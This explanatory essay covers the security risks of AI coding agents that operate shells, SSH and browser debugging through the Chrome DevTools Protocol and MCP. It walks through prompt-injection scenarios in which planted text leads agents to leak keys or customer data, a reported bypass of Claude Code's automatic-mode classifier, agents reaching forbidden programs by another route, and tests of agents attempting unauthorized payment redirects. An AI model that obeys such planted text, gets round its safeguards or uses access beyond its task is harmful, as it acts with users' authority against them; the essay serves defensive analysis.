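# Developer tools in the hands of AI agents: shells, SSH and browser debugging as a source of risk

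## How language models came to operate developer tools

Developer tools are programs that people use to write, run and repair other software. The most powerful include the command shell, where a user types instructions to a computer; SSH, which carries such instructions to a remote computer; and a web browser's debugging interface, which lets a programmer inspect a faulty page. Their designers built them for human programmers, or for scripts those programmers had written. Since about 2025, language models have also routinely operated them in commercial coding products, often on a user's own machine and with that user's own accounts.

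### What each tool is for

A shell reads a line of text, usually the name of a program and the files it should work on, and carries it out. For example, a programmer can type one line to find which of four hundred files holds the sales-tax rate and have the answer a second later. The GNU Project's *What is a shell?*, part of the manual for the widely used shell Bash, describes a shell as both a command interpreter and a programming language. Users can save a series of commands in a file, which then becomes a command with the same status as those that came with the system. A shell can also run without anyone at the keyboard by reading commands from a file or a string of text. Nobody had to redesign the shell for language models because it already accepted text, which is what they produce.

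SSH (Secure Shell) does the same job at a distance. *The SSH (Secure Shell) Remote Login Protocol* (Ylonen, 1995) introduced it as a program for logging into another computer over a network, running commands there and moving files between machines. If a shop's website goes down, for example, its administrator can log in to the server from home, read the last lines of the error log and restart the program that stopped. SSH encrypts the traffic and checks identities at both ends, so that the administrator reaches the right server and the server admits only authorized users. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) lists interactive shell sessions among the standard uses, and in practice the administrator mostly gets a shell on a different machine.

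Developers use a browser's debugging interface to find faults in web pages. If a picture is missing from a page, for example, a developer can open the browser's DevTools panel and look for the request that failed. In Chrome and related browsers, the panel communicates with the browser through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), which allows tools to "instrument, inspect, debug and profile" the browser, according to Google's *Chrome DevTools Protocol*. The panel was originally meant to be the protocol's main client, but most programs that use the protocol now come from outside the Chromium project, according to Chromium's *Chrome DevTools Protocol Contribution Guidelines*. Many of these programs are automated tests that click through a website to check whether anything has broken, and language models use the protocol too.

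### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. An agent is a language model run in a loop by software that carries out the actions the model specifies and returns the results. This software is called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold, and it also supplies the model's prompts, memory, tools and permissions. The model specifies each action in a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its parameters.

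Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A harmless fault will do as an example. Google's *Chrome DevTools (MCP) for your AI agent* (2025) suggests that developers try asking an agent why a few images on a page are not loading, and Osmani (2025), in *Give your AI eyes*, names the browser tools that would help. Put together, the loop runs roughly like this:

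1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of available tools with a description of each, some facts about the machine (such as the current folder), and the user's question about the images.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. In this case it returns a call to open the page. Nothing has happened in the browser yet.
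3. The harness carries out the call. It passes the request to a small server program, which translates it into CDP commands, and Chrome loads the page.
4. The result comes back as text. The harness adds it to the end of the prompt and sends the whole thing to the model again.
5. The model now calls for a list of the page's network requests. The list shows that the image addresses returned "404", the web's code for "not found".
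6. With that in the prompt, the model might call for a shell command that lists the image folder, and the output might show that someone misspelled the folder's name in the page. The model calls for an edit, then reloads the page to check.
7. Eventually the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call, and the loop stops.

The model can affect the browser, the disk or anything else only through the harness at step 3, which makes that step the natural place to put a check. The user may see very little of what happens there. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn in response to one question, and that the main output is often the files it has changed rather than the final message.

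Step 4 puts whatever a tool returns, including the contents of a stranger's web page, in the same prompt as the user's request. If the page contains text that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it, a security failure known as prompt injection.

### MCP compared with a shell

The small server program in step 3 is an MCP server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets such programs offer tools to agents. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released it in late 2024. According to Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol*, every new data source had until then needed its own custom connector. With a shared standard, a developer can write one server for a database, and any compatible application can use it. The Model Context Protocol website compares the standard to a USB-C port and lists ChatGPT, Visual Studio Code and Cursor among the applications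 that support it. In December 2025 the standard moved to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a new body under the Linux Foundation.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that each tool has a name, a description and a schema that formally defines the inputs it accepts. The application gets a list of tools from a server, passes it to the model, and forwards the model's calls to the server. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host, the application that contains the model, responsible for consent and security policy. Servers are not supposed to see the whole conversation or each other.

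A shell can already run nearly everything, but narrower tools limit the harm a model can do. The tool list that Bolin prints for Codex includes one tool of each sort. The shell tool requires only a command, which can be anything, while a weather tool from an MCP server requires a latitude and a longitude. If the server does only what it claims to, about the worst a model can do with the weather tool is ask about the wrong place. A request for the forecast in Oslo is also easier for a person to review than a long shell command, which may not do what it appears to do.

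This argument for MCP as the safer option holds only for narrow tools. The author of an MCP server decides how much each tool can do, and one example in the specification is a tool that accepts a database query as free text. Google's browser server offers small actions such as clicking and scrolling, but Google's *Chrome DevTools for agents* also lists evaluate_script, which runs JavaScript of the model's choosing inside the page. MCP tools can also be less contained than a shell. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach, but Bolin says the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

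Withholding MCP also does not necessarily withhold the tool. According to *Get started with Chrome DevTools for agents*, Google now offers a subset of the same browser functions as a command-line program, which an agent with only a shell could use. MCP is best thought of as a way of packaging tools, which is a separate matter from how powerful those tools are.

The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself. It recommends that there always be a human who can deny a call, but the word it uses is "should", which in standards documents does not create a requirement. The protocol also leaves the design of the user interface to whoever builds the application.

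### From suggesting commands to running them

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a user could ask it for a shell command but had to copy the answer, paste it into a terminal and press Enter. If the command failed, the user pasted the error message back into the chat. The user was doing the job of a harness by hand, and had the chance to read every command before it ran.

The first products for the terminal kept that arrangement. GitHub, the code-hosting company, sold an assistant that had two memorable commands, according to Dev Leader's *The old gh copilot is retired* (2026): "suggest" wrote a shell command and "explain" described what one did. The assistant's retirement gives about as clear a date as there is for the change from suggesting commands to running them. In *Upcoming deprecation of gh-copilot CLI extension* (2025), published on 25 September, GitHub announced that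 it would retire the assistant in a month. It contrasted the assistant's "limited suggestion capabilities" with the replacement, which it called "fully agentic". GitHub also switched off the setting that business customers had used to allow the old assistant so that their administrators could make a new decision about the replacement, evidently because it did not assume that a company that allowed an assistant to suggest commands would also allow one to run them.

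OpenAI launched the Codex command-line agent in April 2025. Google announced its browser server on 23 September that year, two days before GitHub's notice. Google argued that coding agents had been "programming with a blindfold on" because they could not see what their code did in a browser. These are product release dates, and some programmers had surely connected models to shells on their own before then.

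The person's role has kept shrinking since. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes a manual mode and an automatic mode. In manual mode, the agent asks the user before every file edit and shell command. In automatic mode, a program called a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it classifies as risky, without asking the user. In recent versions, interactive sessions start in automatic mode. Within about four years, the usual check on a command passed from the person who typed it to a person who approved it, and then to a program.

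### Dual-use tools

These tools can do damage while working as designed. The command that deletes last year's log files can also delete records that an investigator will want, and SSH can transfer a stolen customer list as easily as a backup. Such tools are called dual-use because they are made for legitimate work but their ordinary functions are also useful to an attacker. A security patch does not help much because there is no defect to fix, and a shell that could not delete files would no longer be useful to its owner.

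Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, take the idea further and treat every component of an agent, from its memory to its guardrails, as a "dual-use interface", where each gain in capability also gives an attacker more to exploit. This seems about right for a shell, but it is probably too strong as a general law, since a weather tool adds a capability and little that anyone could abuse.

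### Weights, harness and tools

People who discuss what "the AI" can do often mean different things, and the word "agent" adds to the confusion because writers define it differently. Bolin uses both "agent" and "harness" for the software around the model. A University of Virginia course on Claude Code teaches that "the agent is the model". Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, uses the word for the whole system that repeatedly calls the model. This definition is the most useful of the three because it leaves separate names for the parts.

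An AI agent consists of a model's weights, a harness and tools. The weights are the very large set of numbers that training produces, and they determine what text the model puts out for a given prompt. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude without tools "can only respond with text". The harness is ordinary software that controls what the model sees and which of its requests are carried out. Each tool comes with its own permissions. A model could do far more harm with a shell on a hospital administrator's laptop than with the same program on an empty test machine.

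The model, the harness and the tools can each be changed separately, without altering any model's weights. The Codex harness works with any model whose provider offers a compatible connection, and a Claude Code user can switch models in the middle of a session. A developer can give an agent a browser by adding a few lines to a configuration file, and an MCP server can change its list of tools while the agent is running.

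When the same model is asked about the missing images, the harm it can do depends on its tools and access. In a chat window with no tools, the worst result is bad advice. With Google's browser server in its default state, the agent works in a browser profile separate from the user's own. If it is connected to a browser where the user is already logged in to accounts, Google warns that it "can effectively act on your behalf". With a shell on the developer's laptop, it can run any command the developer could. If the developer's SSH keys are on that laptop, this may include commands on the servers that run the business, and a misreading could take the shop offline.

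The same weights can do more or less harm depending on the tools they are connected to, so testing a model alone does not fully assess an agent built on it. An agent that deletes files is a combination of weights, harness, tools and permissions, and the user often adds the final pieces. A laboratory that tested the model in March could not have examined a browser connection that a customer added in April. Testing the model is still attractive because the weights don't change, one company is responsible for them, and a single set of results seems to apply to every product that uses them.

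## Ambient authority: acting with the user's permissions

A coding agent on a developer's laptop has the same access as the developer, because the operating system treats it as one of the developer's programs (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, 2026). Computer security calls this kind of permission ambient authority, a term much older than language models.

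### What the term means

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The "user" here is whatever makes the request, often a program. The paper's analogy is a world of doors without keys, where a door opens for anyone who has permission to enter. Files on Unix systems work this way. A program requests a file by name, without specifying which permission it is relying on, and the operating system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under.

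Ambient authority is much broader than permission for a single act. Suppose a shop's owner asks an agent to delete last year's log files. Permission for that act would cover deleting those files once, but ambient authority lets the agent delete any file the owner could, at any time while it is running. Asking the owner to approve each command only partly limits this risk, because an approved command still runs with all the account's permissions.

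### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for secure systems. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also gives investigators fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a privilege.

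Another of the eight principles is that the system should check every access to every object. A laptop running an agent can satisfy this principle and still violate least privilege. The operating system checks each file the agent opens against all of the developer's permissions, not just those the current task needs.

Ordinary operating systems have this weakness because they attach permissions to user accounts, so each program gets the full authority of the person who started it. According to Miller and colleagues, systems use accounts for this because accounts are few and administrators know the people behind them, whereas programs start and stop all the time. Miller and colleagues rate least privilege as "infeasible" on standard Unix and Windows file permissions alone, and sandboxes are largely an attempt to add it back.

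### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic example of what can go wrong, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. The staff gave the compiler special permission to write files in SYSX so that it could record, in a file there called STAT, which features of the programming language people used. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. SYSX also contained the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

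A user once gave BILL as the name of the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy finds a flaw in each obvious repair. The compiler could refuse to write in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write debugging output in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to SYSX. It could refuse the name BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff gave the compiler its extra permission. To notice the problem, they would have had to review every place where the compiler wrote a file.

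In Hardy's view, the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the special permission, and could not indicate which one it meant to use for which file. A program in this position is a deputy, and someone had confused it into misusing its authority. Miller and colleagues stress that the compiler was entitled to write in SYSX and that its mistake was to use that access for the wrong purpose.

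Tymshare first added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred a system in which a reference to a file is also the permission to use it. To get debugging output, a user would have to give the compiler a reference to the output file, and a user without access to BILL would have no reference to BILL to give. These references are called "capabilities", a term unrelated to the capabilities of an AI model.

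### What developer tools assume

Shells and SSH are built on the assumption that whoever has access is a trusted person who intends the commands they enter. An SSH server checks the administrator's key at login and from then on accepts any command the account allows. This is reasonable when a person is typing, because the administrator chooses the command, wants its result, owns the credentials and can answer for what happens. With an agent, the actor choosing an action, the user who asked for the work, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be different, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes.

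Putting a model in the administrator's seat changes at least four things:

- The model reads strangers' text as it works. Vyskočil and colleagues count it as a benefit that an agent can look up missing information on the internet, but the text it finds may contain instructions. Administrators read strangers' web pages too, but they don't usually take orders from them.
- It works fast, and often in parallel. One user can run many agents on separate parts of a job without approving each step, so a wrong assumption may have spread through hundreds of files before anyone looks.
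- It keeps trying. An agent that gets an error message will usually try to fix the problem and carry on, which is a large part of its usefulness. Vyskočil and colleagues also mention reports of agents that could not use a forbidden program and reached the same functions by another route. A person who sees "permission denied" is more likely to take the hint and ask someone.
- It leaves records under the user's name. If a folder disappears, the log may show only that the developer's account deleted it.

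Accountability in these systems depends on such records. In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, a "principal" is the entity that receives authorizations and is "thus the unit of accountability". Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a human, within what that human delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three. An ordinary log seems to meet the first requirement because it always contains a person's name, but that person may not have known about the action.

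### Why prompt injection is a confused-deputy problem

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent will later read, without interacting with the model directly (*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, 2026). Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. They add that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

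An agent can be misused in the same way as Hardy's compiler. It runs under the developer's account, so it can open the developer's files and log in to the developer's servers. Someone who writes a web page has no such access, but if text on the page gets the agent to do these things, that person has used the developer's authority.

The fit isn't perfect. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) keeps the term "confused deputy" for cases where an authenticated user gets an agent to use permissions that the user lacks, for example an employee who asks an agent with access to the personnel database for everyone's salary. Hardy's story fits this narrow definition, since the person who typed BILL was a real user of the system. The author of a web page isn't a user of the agent at all. *Silent Egress* (2026) finds another difference: in traditional cases it is unclear whom the deputy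 is serving, while with an agent it is unclear what the user intended. ​​​​‌​​​​‌​​​​‌​​​​‌​​​​

The wider use of the term still seems right, and Surapani and colleagues use it this way when they treat prompt injection as a way for untrusted content to trigger actions with the user's authority.

Hardy's remedy fits AI agents less well than his diagnosis does. A compiler's code can specify which permission goes with which file, but a language model receives everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no firm boundary between instructions and data. For this reason David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls models an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that designers can reduce the risk but not remove it. Even if an agent had a separate key for each purpose, the model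 would still choose which one to use, and a stranger's text could influence that choice.

David C relays a simple rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This would work, but it would make agents less useful to programmers. An agent that had just read a stranger's bug report would lose shell access just when it needed to run the code and reproduce the bug.

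Models have become much harder to fool. Willison (2026), a programmer who documents prompt injection, reports that an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic tested three of the company's models in Claude Code's automatic mode, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. Later in August 2026, the researcher Johann Rehberger described a way to bypass that mode that reportedly worked 80% of the time. Willison then accepted a reader's point that this wasn't classic prompt injection, because the attack relied on surrounding files and the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. So even a model that never obeyed a stranger could do harm with the user's permissions, by running a stranger's code or by making a mistake.

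### When a tool permits more than the task needs

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, May 2026) examines agents that run in privileged environments such as cloud servers. It assumes that agents are "benign but fallible", that attackers can influence them only through what they read, and that the underlying systems work as designed. It describes an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T its tools, E the environment it runs in and P the authority available to it. Risk arises when P exceeds the minimum the task requires and the agent can use the excess through its tools.

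In one scenario, a coding agent needs a shell to search a company's code, run tests and write documentation. The container it runs in also holds passwords and keys for other services, has access to the company's internal network and can write to shared files. An attacker places text in the project's documentation that leads the agent to run commands it shouldn't. Those commands also have access to the keys and send them to the attacker, without any software malfunctioning.

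Goel separates two faults here. A "capability–intent mismatch" is a gap between what a tool permits and what the task needs, such as a shell that can contact any server when the job is to run tests. "Ambient authority leakage" comes from the agent's environment, in this case the keys that happened to be in the container. The two faults need different remedies, because the company can probably remove the keys but can't remove the shell without ending the work.

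Agents can also extend access in less obvious ways. A sandboxed agent may be able to start an automated pipeline that tests and releases software, and the pipeline runs outside the sandbox with credentials for the live product. An agent that serves a whole company may have wider access than any one employee, so employees can use it to get documents they couldn't open themselves, which makes the agent a confused deputy in the narrow sense.

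Goel also ran a small experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, running each of four situations ten times without a remedy and ten times with one:

| What could go wrong | Remedy | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent uses a shell when file tools would do | Allow only listed tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The agent follows instructions in project files | Filter the content | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
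| The agent reads secrets in its environment | Remove the secrets | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| A pipeline script leaks secrets | Check scripts against a policy | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Removing authority worked better than trying to keep bad text away from the model. This gives some support to Goel's view that much of the problem lies in deployment, but the evidence is weak because ten runs is very few and an agent can't read secrets that are no longer there. The label "unsafe" is also broad. It covers any action beyond the task's intended scope, and the four unsafe runs in the top row leaked nothing. Given the results that Willison reports, the 9 in 10 figure for injection is a poor guide to the best current products.

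### Hard cases

A cron job is a command that a computer runs on a schedule, such as a backup at two each morning. If it runs under an administrator's account, it has ambient authority in the sense that Miller and colleagues define, and often far more of it than a backup needs. Yet few people worry about it as they do about agents, because the job's author fixed the commands in advance and text in the files it copies won't normally change them. Ambient authority therefore only partly explains why agents are risky. It determines how much harm a program can do, but the risk also depends on who can influence what the program does.

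An agent with a user's permissions resembles a careless contractor with the same access. Contractors misread requests, fall for fraudulent emails and delete the wrong folder, and one with an administrator's login could do as much damage as an agent with that login. The main differences are that a contractor usually has a separate account, so the logs show who did what, and has a contract and a reputation to lose. Giving agents separate accounts too would fix the records, but it would limit the harm only if those accounts had fewer permissions than the users' own.

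Limiting an agent to one narrow permission may not remove the risk. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes between deciding which tools an agent has and deciding whether a particular call, with its particular values, is allowed. An agent that can only change where a merchant's payments go can still send them to a thief. Mellafe Zuvic audited three popular frameworks for building agents and found that all of them limited the available tools by default, but none had a mandatory check on the values in each call. In a test with simulated payments, one framework let an agent redirect payments to an attacker's account. A separate program with a list of approved accounts that the model could not edit blocked the identical call.

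Narrow permissions are still worth having, but the worst misuse of a single payment tool may do great damage. The choice of model also matters. In a sweep of 27 models that Mellafe Zuvic cites, cheaper models attempted the unauthorized call 60% of the time on average, against 19% for the leading models.

### The objection that scripts have always had this authority

One view is that agents add nothing new and the usual advice about permissions is enough. Programmers have run scripts under their own accounts for decades, and a faulty script can erase a disk as thoroughly as any agent can.

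The objection is right about the authority. It is also right that some scripts already run strangers' code, as installing a software package often does. But an agent has one advantage over a script, because it may notice when something is wrong. Willison notes that in some of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected the harmful program and tried to stop it.

The objection leaves out when the commands are chosen. A script's author writes them beforehand, so a colleague can read them before anything runs. Fixed code can also be confused, as Hardy's compiler was, but only where it accepts outside input, and a reviewer can at least list those places. An agent chooses its commands as it works, and any text it reads along the way may affect them. A reviewer can examine the user's request and the agent's permissions in advance, but of the two, only the permissions firmly limit what the agent can do.

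## Browser debugging and the Chrome DevTools Protocol

Many of a person's most valuable permissions come from online accounts, such as email, a bank or the admin page of an online shop, rather than from the files on their laptop. The browser stays signed in to these accounts so that the user doesn't have to retype passwords. An agent that connects to this browser through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP) can use the accounts too.

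### What a CDP client can see and do

In CDP, a program called the client connects to the browser and sends it commands, and the browser returns results. The browser also sends events, which are notices that something has happened, such as a page requesting an image. Google groups commands and events by subject into "domains", including one for page content and one for network traffic.

Many of the protocol's commands perform one small action. In an example from Google's *A look back in time*, a history of automated browser testing, a click takes one command to press the mouse button at a given point on the page and another to release it. Other commands intercept network requests or make a desktop browser behave like a phone in another city.

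Together these commands give a client nearly complete control of the browser. According to natorion's *When your user is an AI agent*, the client can read every open tab, fill in forms, run its own JavaScript in any page and read all the browser's cookies. Natorion works on Google's browser tools for agents but was writing in a personal capacity.

### Why the protocol assumes a trusted client

CDP does not check who the client is, and it has no password or key of its own. It is described by natorion as a "full-access admin API" whose security has to come from whatever surrounds it. This made sense when the client was the DevTools panel, because the person using it was already at the browser and needed to see everything. For example, a developer who wants to know why customers can't log in may have to look at the login cookie.

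Chromium's *Chrome DevTools Frontend Security Policy & Threat Model* makes a similar assumption. It treats running code in a page as an intended function of DevTools. It excludes from its threat model the display of cookies and access tokens, as well as attacks that persuade a developer to connect to a malicious debugging port. These rules are sensible for a debugger, but they suggest that the browser is working as designed when an agent reads a user's cookies through CDP.

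Under a separate rule, the policy treats prompt injection in DevTools' built-in AI features as an ordinary bug. It counts as a security vulnerability only if it crosses the boundary between websites or executes unauthorized CDP commands. This distinction seems reasonable, since a wrong answer about a page's layout does little harm.

### Why a signed-in session is valuable

When a user signs in, the website gives the browser a session cookie, a piece of text that the browser sends back with every later request as proof that the user has signed in. According to Help Net Security's *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials*, these cookies often last a long time, so thieves can use stolen ones to get into accounts without a password, and also sell them in bundles.

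An agent in a signed-in browser can act as the user without copying the session cookie. When it clicks a button, the browser attaches the cookie to the request, and the website treats the request as the user's. This is ambient authority again, but here it extends to every company whose website the user is signed in to.

### From automated tests to stolen sessions

Programmers were automating browsers long before language models could. The Selenium and WebDriver projects began in the 2000s, according to Google's history, and merged in 2011. The merged project became a web standard in 2018. It worked in all the major browsers but lacked some of the finer controls available in CDP, which a programming library called Puppeteer adopted for automation. A programmer writes an instruction to click a button, and Puppeteer translates it into CDP commands. Google's *Puppeteer* lists uses such as taking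 screenshots, making PDFs and testing complex pages. Google's browser server for agents also uses Puppeteer, so a model's tool call reaches Chrome by much the same route as an automated test.

Chrome accepts commands from outside programs through a feature called remote debugging. For years, anyone could turn it on with a startup option, and any program on the computer could then connect. This made it useful for test software, but also for infostealers, which are malicious programs that collect passwords and cookies.

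Remote debugging became more attractive to thieves after Google blocked an easier way to steal Chrome's cookies. Windows had protected the stored cookies from other users of the same computer, but not from a malicious program running as the same user (Google, 2024). Chrome 127 therefore tied the encryption to Chrome's own identity, so that other programs could no longer decrypt the cookies with a simple request to Windows.

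Harris (2025), in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security*, reports that Chrome's new cookie encryption substantially reduced account hijacking with stolen cookies. More attackers then began using remote debugging to get cookies, Harris reports, a method people had discussed since 2018. Harris relies partly on Google's internal data and gives no numbers, but *Katz and Mouse Game*, from the security company Elastic, also lists remote debugging among the ways infostealers got around the encryption.

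Harris announced Google's response on 17 March 2025. From Chrome 136, the browser ignores the remote debugging option with the default profile, where most people keep their accounts. To use it, developers have to point Chrome to a separate data folder, which has a different encryption key. Automated tests can still run as before in Chrome for Testing, a version of the browser made for them.

The change mostly protects people who never debug anything, which is nearly everyone. A debugging client can still reach developers' usual accounts if they sign in to them in the separate folder. JetBrains' *Javascript Debugger*, a support page from a maker of programming tools, tells users who miss their extensions and settings to save their preferred browser data in such a folder.

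*Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) still called session theft a "prevalent threat" when it announced a feature in Chrome 146 for Windows that ties a session to one device. This should make a stolen cookie much less useful on a thief's computer. The feature won't restrain a misdirected agent, though, because the agent uses the session on the device it is tied to. According to SpecterOps' *Return of the Cookie Monster* (2026), code already running on a computer can still get debugging access to a live, signed-in browser.

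### How agents reached the personal browser

In the public preview of September 2025, Google's Chrome DevTools MCP server kept agents in a separate browser profile by default, so they started without being logged in to the user's accounts. On 11 December 2025, Google announced in *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) that agents could connect to a browser the user already had open, which it said many users had requested. The feature, which Google now calls auto-connect, needed Chrome 144, then in beta. Google released the stable version of the whole package on 19 May 2026. *Streamline your AI coding workflow with Chrome DevTools for agents 1.0* (2026) describes a separate, sandboxed browser as the usual arrangement and auto-connect as a way to hand over a session when a task requires a login. By July 2026, weekly downloads had reached about 2.5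 million, up from 140,000 at launch, according to the slide presentation *Chrome DevTools MCP*.

In March 2025 Google announced that it would block remote debugging of the default profile, and less than nine months later it announced auto-connect, a new way to do it. The two decisions are more consistent than they look, because the old option let any program on the computer connect without the user noticing, while auto-connect requires the user to approve each connection. But an infostealer and a helpful agent need the same access, and the user now has to tell them apart.

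Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* warns that a user who approves the connection gives the agent access to "all data in your browser profile", including open tabs, cookies and other stored data. It advises using the feature only with trusted agents. The instructions published with the software add that a connected client can change data as well as read it. For the older method, which opens a debugging port, Google warns that any application on the machine can connect, and tells users not to visit sensitive websites while the port is open.

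Google also advises users not to share sensitive information they don't want agents to have. This advice is hard to follow in a personal browser, where the agent can access whatever the user's accounts contain.

The server's instructions say that Google collects usage statistics by default and that the performance tools may send the addresses of tested pages to a Google service, though users can turn both off. Google's auto-connect guide therefore goes too far when it says that the server runs locally and does not send browser data, session tokens or telemetry to Google. For most users, where the model runs matters more for privacy. If it runs on a provider's servers, the harness sends the provider whatever the agent reads from the page.

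### One agent, two browsers

In an example from Google's auto-connect guide, a developer has a staging copy of a company dashboard open, which is used to test changes before customers see them. On a chart of user activity, the label for Friday doesn't appear on hover, and the developer asks an agent to find out why.

Suppose the developer tries this twice, with the same model, harness and protocol, and gives the agent only browser tools. The first time, the agent gets a fresh, separate profile, opens the dashboard and finds a sign-in page. The second time, it connects to the developer's own browser and sees the chart at once. That browser is also signed in to the developer's email, the company's bank and the live dashboard that customers use.

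| Source of harm | Fresh, separate profile | Signed-in browser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An error by the agent | Public websites, and local or internal pages that need no login | Anything the developer can change in a signed-in account, including the live dashboard |
| A prompt injection | Information already in the agent's prompt, and pages that need no login | The same, plus email, bank records and customer data, with the power to act in the developer's name |
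| A malicious user | Little more than any new browser on that network would offer | Every signed-in account, including accounts that belong to someone else |

An agent can cause harm by mistake, without any attacker. In another of Google's examples, the agent fixes a Submit button that overlaps the bottom of a page and checks the result in the user's open tab. If it also clicks the button to test it, it may submit a real order or a half-finished form. In the fresh profile, a sign-in page would usually prevent this, unless the site needs no login. A developer's local test site may well not need one, and if it is connected to a live database, the fresh profile offers little protection.

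Suppose a customer attempts a prompt injection by leaving a comment on the dashboard with instructions for any agent that reads it. The model is about equally easy to fool in both browsers, but a successful injection can do much more in the signed-in one. Browsers limit what one website can read from another, but natorion points out that these rules were not designed to protect an agent from a page it is reading. An agent with access to both the dashboard and email tabs could copy a customer list from the dashboard into an email. The fresh profile has no customer list to read, although the agent could still send out anything the developer had put in its prompt, such as unpublished code.

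Who owns the accounts open in the browser matters most when the user is malicious. A dishonest developer gains speed from an agent but no new access, because they could already open everything in that browser. The danger is greater when someone else gives the instructions, such as a visitor at an unlocked laptop or a colleague who can send requests to a shared agent. That person could use the developer's accounts, much as the user Hardy describes used the compiler's permission to overwrite the billing file.

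The profile starts fresh, but Google's server keeps it between runs by default and shares it among all copies of the server on the machine. If the developer signs in to the staging dashboard there on Monday, an agent working on an unrelated task on Thursday may still have access to it. The "isolated" option creates a temporary profile and deletes it when the browser closes. Even then, the browser runs on the developer's laptop and normally uses its network connection, so it may reach internal company pages that an outsider couldn't.

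### Is the benefit worth the exposure?

With a browser, an agent can load a page and press its buttons to check whether its code works, instead of guessing. When Google launched the preview, it said that browser access improves agents' accuracy, but it gave no measurements. The 1.0 release added audits of accessibility and general quality, and tools for finding memory leaks, which are faults that make a page use more and more memory.

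Most of this benefit doesn't require access to the user's accounts. A developer working on a local copy of a site can usually let the agent test it in a separate browser profile, which seems to add little exposure.

A signed-in browser helps with a narrower set of problems. Some pages require a login that the agent can't complete, and some websites refuse sign-ins from a browser under automated control. A fault may also appear only after a long series of steps, such as a complicated checkout, that the developer would rather not repeat. A test account in a separate profile would cover many of these cases, and a mistake by the agent could then damage that account but not the developer's email.

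For a coding agent on a developer's own machine, natorion considers the remaining risk of browser access comparable to that of terminal access, since a developer who installs packages already lets strangers' code run there, and an agent with a shell could read the browser's cookie file anyway. This is a fair reply to people who worry about the browser while giving the agent an unrestricted shell, but it understates the difference. Chrome encrypts its stored cookies, whereas an agent can use a live session immediately. Many developers also run the agent's shell in a sandbox, and Google advertises auto-connect as a way to "bypass sandbox limitations".

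### The consent dialog

Before an agent can use auto-connect to reach a personal browser, the user has to turn on remote debugging in Chrome's developer settings. Chrome then asks for permission each time the server requests a connection and shows a banner for as long as the session lasts. According to natorion, approval ends when the tool disconnects or the browser restarts, and users cannot approve all future connections at once.

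This is a good defense against a connection the user didn't expect, because a dialog that appears when nobody has asked an agent to do anything is a strong sign that something is wrong.

Chrome's permission dialog is a much weaker defense against an agent the user invited than against an uninvited one. The user gives permission before the agent has read anything, and Chrome doesn't show the dialog again if the agent later encounters a prompt injection. A developer who clicks Allow for help with one chart also gives the agent access to every open window in the selected profile. Signing out of a bank's site first would help, but closing its tab wouldn't help much, because the cookie would stay in the profile and the agent could open the site again.

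The dialog may also become less effective with repetition, because people who see the same question every morning will probably stop reading it. Keeping it still seems right. Users have asked Google to let Chrome remember their approval, but natorion reports that the team had discussed several ways of doing this and released none, because each could give other programs a way in.

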